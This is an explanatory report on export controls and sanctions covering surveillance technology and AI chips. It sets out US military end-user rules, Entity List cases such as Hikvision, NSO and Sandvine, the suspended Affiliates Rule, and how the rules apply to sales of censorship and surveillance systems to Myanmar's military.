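Companies objected to listing facial recognition when BIS consulted them in 2020. They argued that the technology was so common and had so many uses that a list entry could not single out the abusive ones, and that any entry would soon be outdated. Carmakers were developing it to recognise drivers, and airports were using it for security. A broad control could hurt these products and leave the market to foreign competitors.

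Half of the 22 comments supported controls based on end use or end user instead. The proposed control on foreign security services largely followed that advice, and BIS excluded phones, cars and buildings from the facial recognition entry. The usual industry objections are therefore much weaker against the 2024 proposal than against a general control on facial recognition. Companies would still have had to work out which customers counted as security bodies, which is hard when a reseller or private contractor places the order.

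Foreign competition is a more serious concern. Chinese companies sell complete surveillance systems, and a ministry that can't buy American software may be able to buy theirs. In that case, a refusal protects nobody directly, though it still keeps the American company from taking part in the abuse. Refusals probably do more good for products that buyers depend on Western companies to supply, such as the best phone-hacking tools, than for face matching, which is widely available.

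Companies also worry that officials may judge unevenly, finding human rights risks in a rival country and overlooking them in an ally. US treatment of the UAE gives some support to this worry. But a published test gives critics a standard to hold the government to, and exporters can compare their own cases with earlier decisions if the government publishes enough about them.

### Objections from EU governments

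The European Commission's 2016 proposal went much further than the final regulation, with a separate EU list of surveillance technology and a broader catch-all for human rights abuses. In 2018 nine governments, including those of Britain, Italy, Poland and Sweden, argued in a joint paper against controls that applied only in the EU. They feared that buyers would switch to suppliers elsewhere, so European companies would lose business with little benefit to human rights.

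The European Parliament wanted strong human rights controls, and the two sides compromised in November 2020. They dropped the separate list and kept the catch-all, but only for covert surveillance and only when the exporter knows about the abuse or the authorities step in. The difficulty with facial recognition cameras results largely from that compromise.

The regulation requires the Commission to evaluate it between September 2026 and September 2028. In January 2024 the Commission said it would bring the evaluation forward to 2025. Its 2026 report on delegated powers dealt with updates to the lists and left the definition of a cyber-surveillance item unchanged. Removing the word "covert" from the definition would require new legislation, which Parliament and national governments in the Council would both have to approve.

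## Controls that follow the buyer

A control based on the buyer can restrict an ordinary server without requiring a definition of surveillance technology. The United States has such controls for armed forces, national police and intelligence agencies in certain countries, and for parties named on its Entity List.

### Armed forces, police and intelligence agencies

The military end-user rule in the EAR covers the armed forces, national police, most government intelligence agencies, and anyone whose work is intended to support military uses, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.21 Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*. A private shipyard that overhauls warships is therefore covered. The Bureau's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* sets a separate, stricter rule for military intelligence.

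| | Section 744.21 | Section 744.22 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers | Armed forces, national guard, national police, civilian intelligence agencies, and those who support military uses | Intelligence and reconnaissance bodies of the armed forces or national guard |
| Countries where it covers every item subject to the EAR | Russia, Belarus | Russia, Belarus, China, Myanmar, Cambodia, Venezuela, and Country Group E, which includes Iran and North Korea |
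| Countries where it covers only a set list of items | China, Myanmar, Cambodia, Nicaragua, Venezuela | None |
| Licence policy | Presumption of denial, or outright denial for Russia and Belarus except for food and medicine | Presumption of denial |

The fixed list dates from 2007, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote the first version of section 744.21 for China. BIS wanted to keep useful equipment from the Chinese military without requiring licences for most civilian trade. Many advanced items already needed a licence for China, so BIS listed mainly less sensitive goods that would otherwise have shipped without one. The list, *Supplement No. 2 to Part 744*, now ranges from bulk shipments of depleted uranium to ordinary computers and telecommunications equipment.

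*Expansion of Export, Reexport, and Transfer (in-Country) Controls for Military End Use* (2020) lengthened the rule's list of items and extended the Chinese part of the rule to cover military users as well as military uses, which brought in the national police. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, BIS extended the rule beyond the listed items for Russia and Belarus.

The set list leaves out EAR99 items, so an American company needs no licence under section 744.21 to sell an EAR99 face-matching program to China's national police, although it would need one to sell them most servers. The company would need a licence to sell the same program to Russia's national police, and BIS would refuse the application. The rule does not cover Saudi police. The position of city police is less clear everywhere, because the definition covers only "national" police.

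Civilian agencies, which do much of the surveillance of a country's own citizens, come under section 744.21, the weaker of the two rules. China's Ministry of State Security, for example, is an intelligence agency but not part of the armed forces, so section 744.22 does not apply to it. An American company could sell it EAR99 software unless another control applied.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes a Military End-User List, but it is only a partial guide to buyers inside the countries concerned. As of August 2026, BIS had listed nobody under Myanmar or Cambodia, so exporters selling there have to judge each buyer themselves. Chinese military end users outside China count as such only if they are on the list. BIS's summaries can also mislead, as its introductory description of section 744.22 omits Belarus and Cambodia, although the section itself names both.

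Under controls introduced in its *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021), BIS also requires US citizens, permanent residents and companies to get a licence before knowingly supporting military intelligence bodies, even when no American product is involved. An interception system made in China may be entirely outside the EAR, for example, but an American engineer would need a licence to maintain it for Venezuelan military intelligence.

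In December 2022, Congress extended BIS's authority over such work to foreign military, security and intelligence services in general. BIS's pending proposal, *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024), would apply that authority to military support and civilian intelligence.

### How the Entity List works

The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the Entity List. The Commerce Department chairs the committee, which also includes the State, Defense and Energy departments and, where appropriate, the Treasury. It can add a party by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

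The standard of evidence is low. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control Policy* (2024), the committee needs only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts". It does not have to prove that anyone broke the law or give the party a hearing first.

BIS can add a company to the Entity List because of risk alone. In November 2026 it listed Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, and six other companies in Southeast Asia because of a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS did not say any diversion had occurred. Lawmakers were nevertheless asking why the listing had taken so long, according to International Business Times' *US Blacklists Nvidia-Linked Firm Over China Chip Fears* (2026).

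Each entry on the list specifies which items need a licence and how BIS will review applications. Most entries cover everything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items, and licence exceptions generally do not apply. The licence requirement applies whether the listed party is the buyer, an intermediary or the final user. Goods already in transit can often still be delivered for a short time. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Entity List Export Restrictions Modified* describes a rule that gave such shipments about a month.

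The committee's approval does not guarantee a listing. By June 2026 an interagency panel had approved adding the AI company DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026). Zawya's *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* reports that BIS had by then gone longer without updating the list than at any time in over a decade. BIS added 143 parties in 2025, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), and none in the first half of 2026.

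A listed party can apply in writing to be removed, arguing that the committee had the facts wrong or that the party's conduct has changed. BIS removed one entity in China in November 2025 partly because of commitments to improve export compliance, according to KPMG's *U.S. BIS removes entity, aliases from Entity List* (2025). Learn Laws' *U.S. Commerce Department Removes Turkish Entity From Export Control Entity List* (2026) reports that BIS removed an Istanbul company in August 2026.

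Removal can also be part of a diplomatic bargain. In 2020 BIS listed the forensic science institute of China's Ministry of Public Security over abuses in Xinjiang. It removed the institute in November 2023, when the United States wanted China's help against the fentanyl trade. BIS did not require the institute to show that its role in Xinjiang had changed.

### Xinjiang and the camera makers

In October 2019 BIS listed 28 Chinese parties for their part in the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Twenty were government bodies, mostly police. The other eight were companies, including Hikvision and Dahua, two of the world's largest makers of surveillance cameras, and SenseTime and Megvii, which develop facial recognition. The listings required a license for every item subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial for applications covering nearly all of those items.

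BIS listed a Xinjiang textile company over alleged forced labour. The company challenged the government's power to do this, but in 2022 a federal appeals court sided with the government. BIS then issued a rule that wrote the protection of human rights into its listing criteria, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions May Be Imposed for Human Rights Violations*. The same rule added 11 parties in China, Myanmar, Russia and Nicaragua to the list.

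Hikvision and Dahua both grew after the 2019 listings. Hikvision stockpiled parts and replaced American ones, and its annual revenue rose from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to about 92 billion in 2024. Dahua's revenue grew more slowly. The companies did not depend on American suppliers, because cameras do not need the most advanced chips and suppliers in China and elsewhere could provide most of what they had bought from the United States. Both might still have grown faster without the listings.

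SenseTime and Megvii had more trouble, mainly with investors. Megvii was planning to sell shares in Hong Kong when BIS listed it, and it let that application lapse. It later applied in Shanghai and withdrew in 2024. SenseTime raised about $740 million by selling shares in Hong Kong in December 2021, after a delay of several days that followed a separate Treasury ban on American investment in the company. Both companies were losing money, so the BIS listings explain only part of their difficulties.

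All four companies still appear to be on the list.

### The spyware companies and Sandvine

BIS listed the Israeli spyware companies NSO Group and Candiru in November 2021. The Commerce Department had evidence that foreign governments had used the companies' tools to target journalists, activists, academics and embassy workers, among others, according to The Washington Times (2021). NSO said that its technology helped prevent terrorism and crime, and that it had ended contracts with agencies that misused it, Arab News reported. The company said it would seek a reversal.

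The listing hurt NSO more than the earlier ones had hurt Hikvision. NSO was heavily in debt, and lenders and potential buyers now had to consider the US blacklisting. In 2022, the American defence contractor L3Harris dropped talks about buying NSO's technology after the White House objected. NSO cut about 100 jobs that year. A 2019 buyout had valued the company at about $1 billion, but American investors reportedly bought it in 2025 for only tens of millions.

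NSO was still on the list in early 2026 and hoping to enter the American market. *Critics pan spyware maker NSO's transparency claims* reports that specialists saw the company's latest transparency report as part of a campaign to get off the list. Unlike earlier reports, it did not include the number of customers NSO had rejected, suspended or dropped over human rights abuses. Separately, a court barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp users in October 2025 (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*).

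In July 2023 BIS listed four companies behind the Predator spyware: Intellexa companies in Greece and Ireland, and Cytrox companies in Hungary and North Macedonia. BIS said it listed them for trafficking in software exploits used to break into information systems, according to HSToday's *Commerce Department Adds Four Entities to Entity List*. The group kept operating, and in March 2024 the Treasury froze the American property of its founder and several of its companies, including an Irish holding company that BIS had not listed. Researchers then saw Predator's activity fall, but later found new servers and apparent new customers. The BIS listings still appear to be in force.

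Sandvine, a Canadian company that sold equipment for inspecting internet traffic, changed the most. Phone and internet companies use this equipment to manage their networks, but governments can also use it to block websites. BIS listed Sandvine in February 2024 because Egypt had used its products for mass monitoring and censorship. Lenders took over the company that summer, and it announced that it would leave 56 countries it considered undemocratic. By October it had left 32 of them. It also promised to put human rights experts in its leadership and give 1% of its profits to protecting internet freedom.

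BIS removed Sandvine that month, less than eight months after listing it. The company became AppLogic Networks in 2025. Its case is the best evidence that a listing can change a company's conduct, though its position was unusual. Most of its important customers and lenders were in the West, and it could leave Egypt without losing its main business, whereas Hikvision could not leave China.

### Subsidiaries and new names

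Exporters can easily check a listing by name, but a company can have many names. BIS has traditionally treated a listing as covering a company's branch offices but usually not a subsidiary that is "legally distinct" from it, even if the listed company owns all of the subsidiary.

When SenseTime sold shares in Hong Kong, it told investors that BIS had listed only its Beijing subsidiary, so the restrictions did not apply to the rest of the group. Hikvision's subsidiaries also stayed off the list at first. BIS listed five of them, all in Xinjiang, in March 2023, more than three years after it listed the parent company.

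If a buyer's parent company is listed, that is a warning sign that the goods may go to the parent, and the seller needs a licence if it knows that they will. But if the subsidiary plans to use the goods itself, the sale may be lawful. A listed company can also have an associate set up a new firm that isn't on any list. This makes more work for BIS, which had to list Megaspeed companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand separately.

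### The half-ownership rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to close this gap in September 2025 with what lawyers call the Affiliates Rule. According to BIS, the rule covers any company that is at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more parties on the Entity List. It applies in much the same way to companies owned by parties on the Military End-User List or by some parties under Treasury sanctions.

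Listed companies' stakes are added together, so if one owns 30% of a chip distributor and another owns 20%, the rule covers the distributor. If the distributor owns half of a third company, the rule covers that company too. An exporter that doesn't know who owns its customer must find out or apply for a licence.

The Treasury had long used a similar test for its financial sanctions. Such a test is harder to evade than a list of names because it covers a new subsidiary from the day it is founded. But a listed company can still avoid the rule by reducing its stake to 49% or putting shares in the name of a friendly investor. The rule also gives exporters much more work, especially where company records are incomplete or closed to foreigners.

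The rule was in force for about six weeks. In November 2025 the United States suspended it for a year, and in exchange China suspended its new export controls on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). Arnold & Porter's *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) notes that BIS went back to the "legally distinct" test.

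A year later BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that China announced on the same day that it would keep its own controls on 16 American entities suspended for another two months. The Affiliates Rule is not in force in December 2026, though some copies of the regulations still include it. It will return in January unless BIS extends the suspension again. Listed companies have had more than a year to rearrange their shareholdings.

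The gap matters less for advanced AI chips than for the ordinary servers, software and components in most surveillance systems, because the separate headquarters test for chips covers foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies whether or not they are listed.

### What a listed company can still do

The Entity List limits a company's purchases from the United States and its purchases of foreign goods that are subject to the EAR, but not its sales. Hikvision can sell cameras to police in Africa or the Gulf without asking BIS, and NSO can sell spyware to any government that Israel lets it supply. A listing does not freeze a company's money or bar Americans from buying its products.

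Other American laws limit some listed companies' sales in the United States. Congress barred federal agencies from buying Hikvision and Dahua cameras in 2018, a year before BIS listed the two companies. In 2022 the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new models of their surveillance equipment for sale in the United States. Between 2019 and 2022, American shops could still introduce new cameras from companies that American suppliers could not freely sell parts to.

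## Whether sales to Myanmar's military are covered

American, European and British rules stop most sales of AI chips and surveillance tools to Myanmar's military. They rarely apply to Chinese companies, which have supplied much of the technology the military uses to watch people. Coverage is less clear for sales to civilian ministries that the generals control and for Chinese systems with American parts.

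Myanmar's military overthrew an elected government on 1 February 2021 and has been fighting its opponents since. US regulations still use the name Burma for the country.

### American rules since the coup

The United States loosened its controls on Myanmar in 2016. It ended a trade embargo of nearly two decades, and that December BIS moved the country out of Country Group D:1, though Myanmar stayed in D:5.

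BIS first responded to the coup on 18 February 2021 by adopting a presumption of denial for items that already required a licence and were going to the defence and home affairs ministries, the armed forces or the security services. This made refusals more likely but did not extend the licence requirement to any new items. The rule of 8 March, in the Federal Register, returned Myanmar to Country Group D:1, which removed several licence exceptions, including one for low-value shipments. It also applied the military end-user rule to Myanmar, along with a separate restriction on selling certain microprocessors to military users.

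On the same day, BIS put four Myanmar bodies on the Entity List: the Ministry of Defence, the Ministry of Home Affairs, and two conglomerates, Myanmar Economic Corporation and Myanmar Economic Holdings Limited. The Ministry of Defence owns both conglomerates and gets revenue from them, according to BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021). The listings require a licence for everything subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial and no licence exceptions.

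These listings cover more items than the military end-user rule, which applies only to a set list of items for Myanmar. The home affairs ministry runs the national police, so an American company needs a licence to sell the police even an EAR99 face-matching program.

BIS listed the defence ministry but not the armed forces, which answer to their commander-in-chief rather than the defence minister. A seller could argue that an army unit is legally distinct from the ministry. BIS would probably reject this, since it said the listings were meant to keep American items from the "military and security services".

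In April 2021 BIS extended its stricter rule on military intelligence to Myanmar and named two bodies: the Office of the Chief of Military Security Affairs, which monitored and interrogated protesters, and the Directorate of Signal, which runs the army's telecommunications network. As Baker McKenzie explains, the extension also restricts work by Americans for either body.

For advanced AI chips, it makes little difference who the buyer is. Any sale of an Nvidia H100 to Myanmar needs a licence and faces a presumption of denial, because the country is in Country Group D:5.

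Under its own sanctions, the Treasury froze the American property of the two conglomerates in March 2021 and that of the defence ministry in June 2023. An American company that wants to sell to the ministry therefore needs the Treasury's permission as well as a licence from BIS.

### European and British sanctions

The EU tightened its sanctions on Myanmar in April 2018, after the military drove hundreds of thousands of Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. It banned the sale to Myanmar of any item on its dual-use list that may be intended for military use or for the armed forces or border guard police. The ban has only narrow exceptions, so a company usually can't get a licence for such a sale.

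A second EU rule covers equipment and software for monitoring or intercepting phone and internet communications. It has its own list, which includes tools for deep packet inspection, which examines the contents of internet traffic as it crosses a network. A company needs prior authorisation to sell a listed tool, and national authorities must refuse if they have reasonable grounds to think Myanmar's government or its agencies would use it for internal repression. The rule applies to civilian ministries as well as the army.

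Both rules depend on lists, and an ordinary office server is on neither list. The EU's military catch-all does not cover such a server either, because it mainly concerns parts for weapons and equipment for making or maintaining them. A German company might therefore lawfully sell the army a server for its payroll, unless the particular buyer is under an asset freeze, whereas an American company would need a licence.

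Britain made similar rules in 2021. They also ban military-related services, including technical assistance, for Myanmar's armed forces, according to a government answer in UK Parliament's *Myanmar* (2026). Baroness Nye, a Labour peer, had asked what Britain had done to keep arms and dual-use goods from the military and how well it had worked. The answer cited 19 earlier rounds of sanctions on 42 people and 39 entities but did not assess their effect.

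The United Nations has no binding arms embargo on Myanmar. In June 2021 the General Assembly voted 119 to 1, with 36 abstentions, to call on all countries to prevent the flow of arms to Myanmar. Only the Security Council could make such a call binding, and China and Russia, which both abstained, have vetoes there. Even a binding arms embargo might not cover surveillance technology.

### A firewall in 26 data centres

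In the best-documented sale, Geedge Networks, a Chinese company founded in 2018, sold Myanmar's authorities a commercial version of the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites in China. Geedge's chief scientist, Fang Binxing, is known as the father of the Great Firewall.

The evidence comes from Geedge's leaked internal files, including staff notes, support tickets, network diagrams and source code. A coalition that included Amnesty International, the research group InterSecLab and several newspapers examined them. *Silk Road of Surveillance* (2025), the report on Myanmar by the activist group Justice For Myanmar, found equipment installed in 26 data centres belonging to 13 internet providers and gateways, including all four national mobile operators.

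At each site, a device taps the optical fibre and sends its internet traffic through Geedge's inspection boxes. The boxes identify which applications people are using, block those on a list and record the rest. Servers store the records for officials to search. Two command centres, in Yangon and the capital Naypyidaw, set the rules for every provider over what appears to be a separate private network.

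Geedge gave the authorities a list of 55 applications to block first, including the messaging app Signal and popular virtual private networks (VPNs), which people use to get round censorship. The system can also link internet use to a mobile subscriber and a nearby phone mast. Geedge advertises that it can decrypt some protected traffic. Even without decryption, the records show which services a person uses and when.

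The files show that Geedge ran a trial from June to November 2022 and trained government engineers during it. The authorities drafted a contract in March 2023 and bought software licences in April 2024. At the end of that April, engineers at the mobile operator Mytel disconnected some of the links without notice, which disrupted control of its traffic, and government staff came to Mytel's offices the next day. This fault is good evidence that the equipment was in use, since it would be unlikely to appear in a sales document. A month after the disconnection, VPNs stopped working across the country.

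Frontiir, a large internet provider, denied having Geedge equipment on its premises, but InterSecLab and Justice For Myanmar both concluded from the files that the denial was false. The owner of ATOM, another operator, would neither confirm nor deny the existence of third-party systems. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Myanmar* page presents the findings as allegations and lists the companies that did not respond.

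How the authorities used the system is less certain. Justice For Myanmar argues that it helps the authorities find and arrest opponents, but calls this a preliminary case that needs further investigation.

The evidence about other suppliers is weaker. In Justice For Myanmar's *The Myanmar junta's partners in digital surveillance and censorship* (2024), a source with knowledge of the project described a "proposed" location-tracking system from CEIEC, a Chinese state-owned company. In 2025, the group reported that CEIEC had supplied the system, but cited only its 2024 report. The claim that a local broker, Mascots Group, arranged the firewall project comes from press reporting.

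### Checkpoints, cameras and phone tools

The authorities also use a Person Scrutinization and Monitoring System (PSMS), which checks people's identities against a central watchlist. It has terminals at checkpoints, hotels and transport hubs, according to *Myanmar's Digital Authoritarianism*, a Fulcrum commentary by the political scientist Su Mon Thazin Aung. The system draws on the national identity database. The regime said it had digitised more than 52 million biometric records for that database by late 2023. The PSMS reportedly flagged at least 1,657 people for arrest between March and May 2025.

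Outsiders know much less about who built PSMS than about the Geedge firewall. Human Rights Myanmar's *Impact of digital surveillance on civic space in Myanmar* (2025) acknowledges that information about the military's surveillance tools comes from leaks, partner organisations and whistleblowers. PSMS reportedly uses Chinese camera networks, but a local security specialist told Fulcrum that the parts were not yet fully connected. Officials still rely heavily on informers and hand-compiled watchlists. An export control on facial recognition would have little effect on checkpoints where soldiers type identity numbers into a database.

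Myanmar's "safe city" projects, which began under the elected government and expanded after the coup, use cameras and software from Huawei, Hikvision and Dahua to recognise faces and number plates. Two local companies, Fisca Security & Communication and Naung Yoe Technologies, imported and maintained the equipment. BIS put both on the Entity List in March 2023, but they can still buy Chinese cameras.

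Western and Israeli companies also sold surveillance tools to Myanmar, mostly before the coup. According to Justice For Myanmar, the Israeli company Cognyte worked with the state telephone operator in 2020 on a system that would let the military listen to calls live. Israel had supposedly stopped defence exports to Myanmar by then. In 2023, an Israeli lawyer asked the attorney general to open a criminal investigation into the deal.

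Police used a device from another Israeli company, Cellebrite, on the phones of two Reuters journalists arrested in 2017. Government budgets that The New York Times obtained after the coup also listed phone-extraction equipment from MSAB, a Swedish company. The budgets show only planned purchases, but MSAB acknowledged that some of its older products had reached Myanmar. It said it no longer sold there because of the EU's ban.

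The sanctions on interception equipment also affected Telenor, the Norwegian company that ran one of the mobile networks. In 2021 it said it was leaving Myanmar because the authorities were pressing it to activate interception equipment, which European sanctions did not allow. It sold the network to a company that became a joint venture between a Lebanese group and Shwe Byain Phyu, a Myanmar conglomerate with military links. The network, now called ATOM, is one of the 13 providers in the Geedge files. The sanctions kept Telenor from taking part in the surveillance, but its former customers are now behind Geedge's firewall.

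These sanctions cover equipment and services, so they did not stop European governments from investing in the providers. Britain's development finance company put $26 million into Frontiir, and its Norwegian and Danish counterparts invested smaller amounts. They all invested in 2019 or later, after the sanctions on surveillance equipment had begun.

### Five sales

The table applies the rules to five products and two buyers: the defence ministry and the National Cyber Security Center, the part of the transport and communications ministry that operates the Geedge system.

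| Product | Sold to the defence ministry | Sold to the cyber centre |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 chip | US licence needed, with a presumption of denial | The same |
| Ordinary American server | US licence needed, with a presumption of denial | US licence needed if the centre is a military end user, otherwise probably not |
| Chinese traffic inspection system with an ordinary American processor inside | Usually outside US law | The same |
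| German software for extracting data from locked phones | Banned by EU sanctions | German licence needed, and refusal likely |
| Chinese camera network with no American content | Outside US, EU and British export law | The same |

Whether the EAR covers the third sale depends on how BIS counts American parts. A foreign-made product bound for Myanmar is generally subject to the EAR if more than 25% of its value comes from American parts that would themselves need a licence for Myanmar. Suppose Geedge builds a cabinet worth $200,000 that contains $60,000 of American parts, or 30% of its value. If all of those parts needed a licence for Myanmar, the cabinet would be subject to the EAR. If they are ordinary processors and network cards that don't need one, none of their value counts and the cabinet is outside the EAR.

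The sale is covered if the cabinet contains an advanced AI chip, because the foreign direct product rule applies to such chips and the servers that hold them. It can also be covered if Geedge ships an American server to Myanmar unmodified, because the server stays subject to the EAR wherever it goes. A processor built into a Chinese product usually does not stay subject to the EAR.

The American company that sold the processor is in a different position from Geedge because its shipment to China is subject to the EAR. It may need a licence if it knows the part is meant for Myanmar's army. It usually won't know, because Chinese manufacturers buy processors in bulk and decide later where to send their finished products.

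For the fifth sale, only China could require an export licence, under its own law. Financial sanctions might still obstruct the sale. A 2023 draft contract for a "secure web gateway", the name of the firewall project, routed the sale through Myanma Foreign Trade Bank. The US Treasury froze that bank's American property in June 2023, but a Chinese seller can avoid the problem if it does not need payment in dollars.

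### Is the transport ministry a military end user?

The second sale is the hardest case because the cyber centre belongs to a civilian ministry that BIS did not list in 2021. An American company selling the centre a server needs a licence under the military end-user rule only if the centre is a military end user or the server is for a military use.

General Mya Tun Oo, a former defence minister, was minister for transport and communications when the ministry bought the Geedge licences in April 2024. But the definition depends on what an organisation is and does, so having a general in charge does not by itself make the ministry part of the army. The Treasury's sanctions on Mya Tun Oo do not automatically cover his ministry either, although an American company that signed a contract with him would risk violating them.

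Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's definition, a civilian body can be a military end user if its work is intended to support "military end uses", which include building, operating and maintaining weapons and other military equipment. Blocking Signal or recording a student's web traffic does not meet this definition, however much it helps the army stay in power. According to Justice For Myanmar, the cyber centre's parent department also leases satellite capacity, some of it for military use. This is closer to the definition because the capacity could support military communications equipment.

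A better argument is that the department is a government intelligence organisation, which the definition also covers. The EAR do not define "intelligence organisation", but the department runs the interception system that gives the military live access to phone calls and other private communications, which is what an intelligence agency does. However, the cyber centre also handles ordinary computer security incidents, and communications regulators in democracies help administer lawful interception without becoming intelligence agencies.

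BIS's pending 2024 proposal on intelligence bodies would make the answer clearer by expressly covering foreign government surveillance organisations and others that act on behalf of intelligence bodies. The proposed addition suggests that the current rule may not clearly cover them.

The ministry's department that intercepts communications for the military is probably a military end user, but the ministry as a whole probably is not, because most of its work concerns areas such as railways, airports and the post. BIS could settle the question by adding the department to the Military End-User List or the Entity List.

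The exporter must also look beyond the buyer named in the contract, because the rule covers an item intended "entirely or in part" for a military end user. If soldiers will operate the server, it doesn't matter that a civilian ministry paid for it. If those soldiers work for the Directorate of Signal, the stricter rule on military intelligence covers every item subject to the EAR, even a network cable. Justice For Myanmar infers from the files that the Naypyidaw command centre may be inside the offices of the military's governing council.

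EU law mostly avoids the difficulty of deciding whether a buyer is military. A European company selling a system like Geedge's would need authorisation because of what the system does and because a government body would use it. However, EU law offers less control over ordinary servers than American law does, because they are not on the interception list.

### What the seller has to know

An exporter breaks the military end-user rule only if it has "knowledge", in the EAR's broad sense, of the military use or user. A company that sold the cyber centre a server in 2022 could plausibly have thought it was for civilian use. That became much harder to claim after June 2024, when Justice For Myanmar reported the department's role in the firewall, and harder still after the 2025 leak.

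The choice of broker can also be a warning sign. Justice For Myanmar found that Mascots Technologies, part of Mascots Group, was a registered supplier to the army's procurement directorate and that its website once offered interception systems and military communications equipment. An exporter could have learned this from public sources. BIS put an associated company, King Royal Technologies, on the Entity List in 2021.

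Suppliers that do not sell directly to Myanmar are harder to hold responsible. ADLINK, a Taiwanese manufacturer, provided hardware to Geedge. According to Hioe (2026), InterSecLab thought it possible that ADLINK did not know what the equipment was for, but said this would suggest that the company relied on what customers told it without investigating them. ADLINK promised an internal audit and cooperation with the authorities. Taiwan's economy ministry declined to discuss individual companies, but said its list of restricted parties refers to UN and partner countries' lists.

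If a circuit board sold to Geedge is subject to the EAR, the American rule on military end users in Myanmar applies only if the supplier knows that the particular board will go to Myanmar, not just that Geedge makes censorship systems. If the supplier never asked Geedge about its customers, BIS would have to show that the supplier had ignored warning signs.

### After the elections

The military held elections in three phases between 28 December 2025 and 25 January 2026, with the main opposition party dissolved. The elections did not change the export rules, because none of the American tests depends on whether the buyer's government won an election. The Commerce Department's undated guide, *U.S. Export Controls*, still describes the 2021 restrictions.

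BIS said in 2021 that its rules were meant to promote a return to democracy, so an administration that accepted the election results would have a political reason to relax the rules. It could also relax them without making any such judgement, as the United States did for Cambodia.

The Trump administration has become more willing to deal with Myanmar's generals. *US officials make rare trip to Myanmar to free former marine* (Regan and Hansler, 2026) reports that US officials visited Naypyidaw in September 2026 and secured the release of a detained American businessman. Reuters reported the following month that Washington had opened talks with the military-installed government, reversing its policy of isolation.

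In July 2025 the Treasury removed several business allies of the generals from its sanctions list, including Suntac Technologies, which it had sanctioned for working in Myanmar's defence sector. On 9 October 2026 it also removed Theint Win Htet, whose listing had been linked to that of Thein Win Zaw, according to OFAC's *Settlement Agreement between the U.S. Department of the Treasury's Office of Foreign* (2026). He is her father and the founder of Shwe Byain Phyu, the conglomerate behind ATOM. Lewis reports in *US lifts sanctions on daughter of Myanmar military-linked businessman* that she had sued to get off the list. Her removal was therefore not necessarily a concession to the generals.

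These removals did not change export controls. If the talks lead BIS to take the defence ministry off the Entity List, or the State Department to lift its arms embargo, that will affect sellers of servers and software much more than the October removal did.

Britain, by contrast, has tightened its sanctions. On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice found Myanmar responsible for genocide against the Rohingya. Four days later Britain formally recognised the genocide and sanctioned five senior officers (DVB, *UK formally recognizes Rohingya genocide, sanctions 5 Myanmar generals*, 2026). It listed four under its Myanmar sanctions and the fifth under its human rights sanctions (Mr. Sanctions, *OFSI updates its Myanmar and Global Human Rights and International Humanitarian Law*, 2026). Britain also plans to outlaw supplying aviation fuel to Myanmar.

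Britain imposed the measures mainly in response to air strikes and the treatment of prisoners. One officer commanded the region where an air strike on a hospital killed 33 civilians. None of the five appears to have been listed for buying surveillance technology, and freezing an officer's bank account does not restrict what his unit can import. The announcement also ended a long gap in new sanctions. Burma Campaign UK had complained in October, in *Two Years Since New UK Sanctions Against Burmese Military* (2026), that the government had stopped systematically identifying and sanctioning the military's sources of money and arms.

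### Has anyone been prosecuted?

The best-known export control cases involving Myanmar predate the coup and concern weapons. In 2006 South Korean prosecutors charged executives of Daewoo International over equipment and technology for an artillery shell factory. In 2009 Japanese police arrested three people over an attempt to send a magnetic measuring device to Myanmar through Malaysia. The device could help in making missiles.

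The Japanese case is closer to a modern sale of surveillance technology, because the device was a dual-use item and the exporters used a third country. But the case involved a single device that customs officers could stop, whereas much of what Geedge supplied was software and training, and its equipment came from a country whose government had no apparent objection.

It is unclear whether anyone has paid a penalty for breaking the American rules of 2021. BIS closes many investigations with a private warning letter, so a lack of public cases would not prove that nobody broke them. In Singapore, two companies that had shipped more than $5 million of equipment to Myanmar's military after the coup were deregistered in 2023. A company can lose its registration without facing any charge, and its owners can start another one. A year later, the network behind the two companies still had an active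 business in Singapore and had opened a new company in Thailand.

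## How the chip controls have been enforced

A licence requirement does little against a buyer who lies about where the chips are going. BIS relies on sellers to notice such lies and on fairly few agents to investigate the ones sellers miss. American prosecutors have brought several large chip-smuggling cases since 2025, but the biggest known investigation, into the Singapore company Megaspeed, has led to no announced charges.

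### From a seller's checks to a criminal trial

Enforcement starts with the exporter's own checks on the buyer. In May 2025 BIS published warning signs specific to AI chips, such as a customer that started business after the October 2022 controls, or a data centre that can't show it has enough power and cooling for the servers it is ordering. According to a March 2026 letter from the Senate Banking Committee, "self-blinding", or avoiding questions about the buyer, would be an aggravating factor in an enforcement case under BIS guidance.

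If BIS suspects a customer, it can tell the exporter in an "is informed" letter that sales to that customer need a licence, which makes it hard for the exporter to claim ignorance later.

BIS officers can also visit the buyer. On a visit after delivery, they typically count the servers, compare serial numbers with the seller's records and ask what the machines are for. They need the host government's consent, and in China the commerce ministry arranges the visits. If a government keeps blocking visits, BIS can restrict sales to the buyers it could not check.

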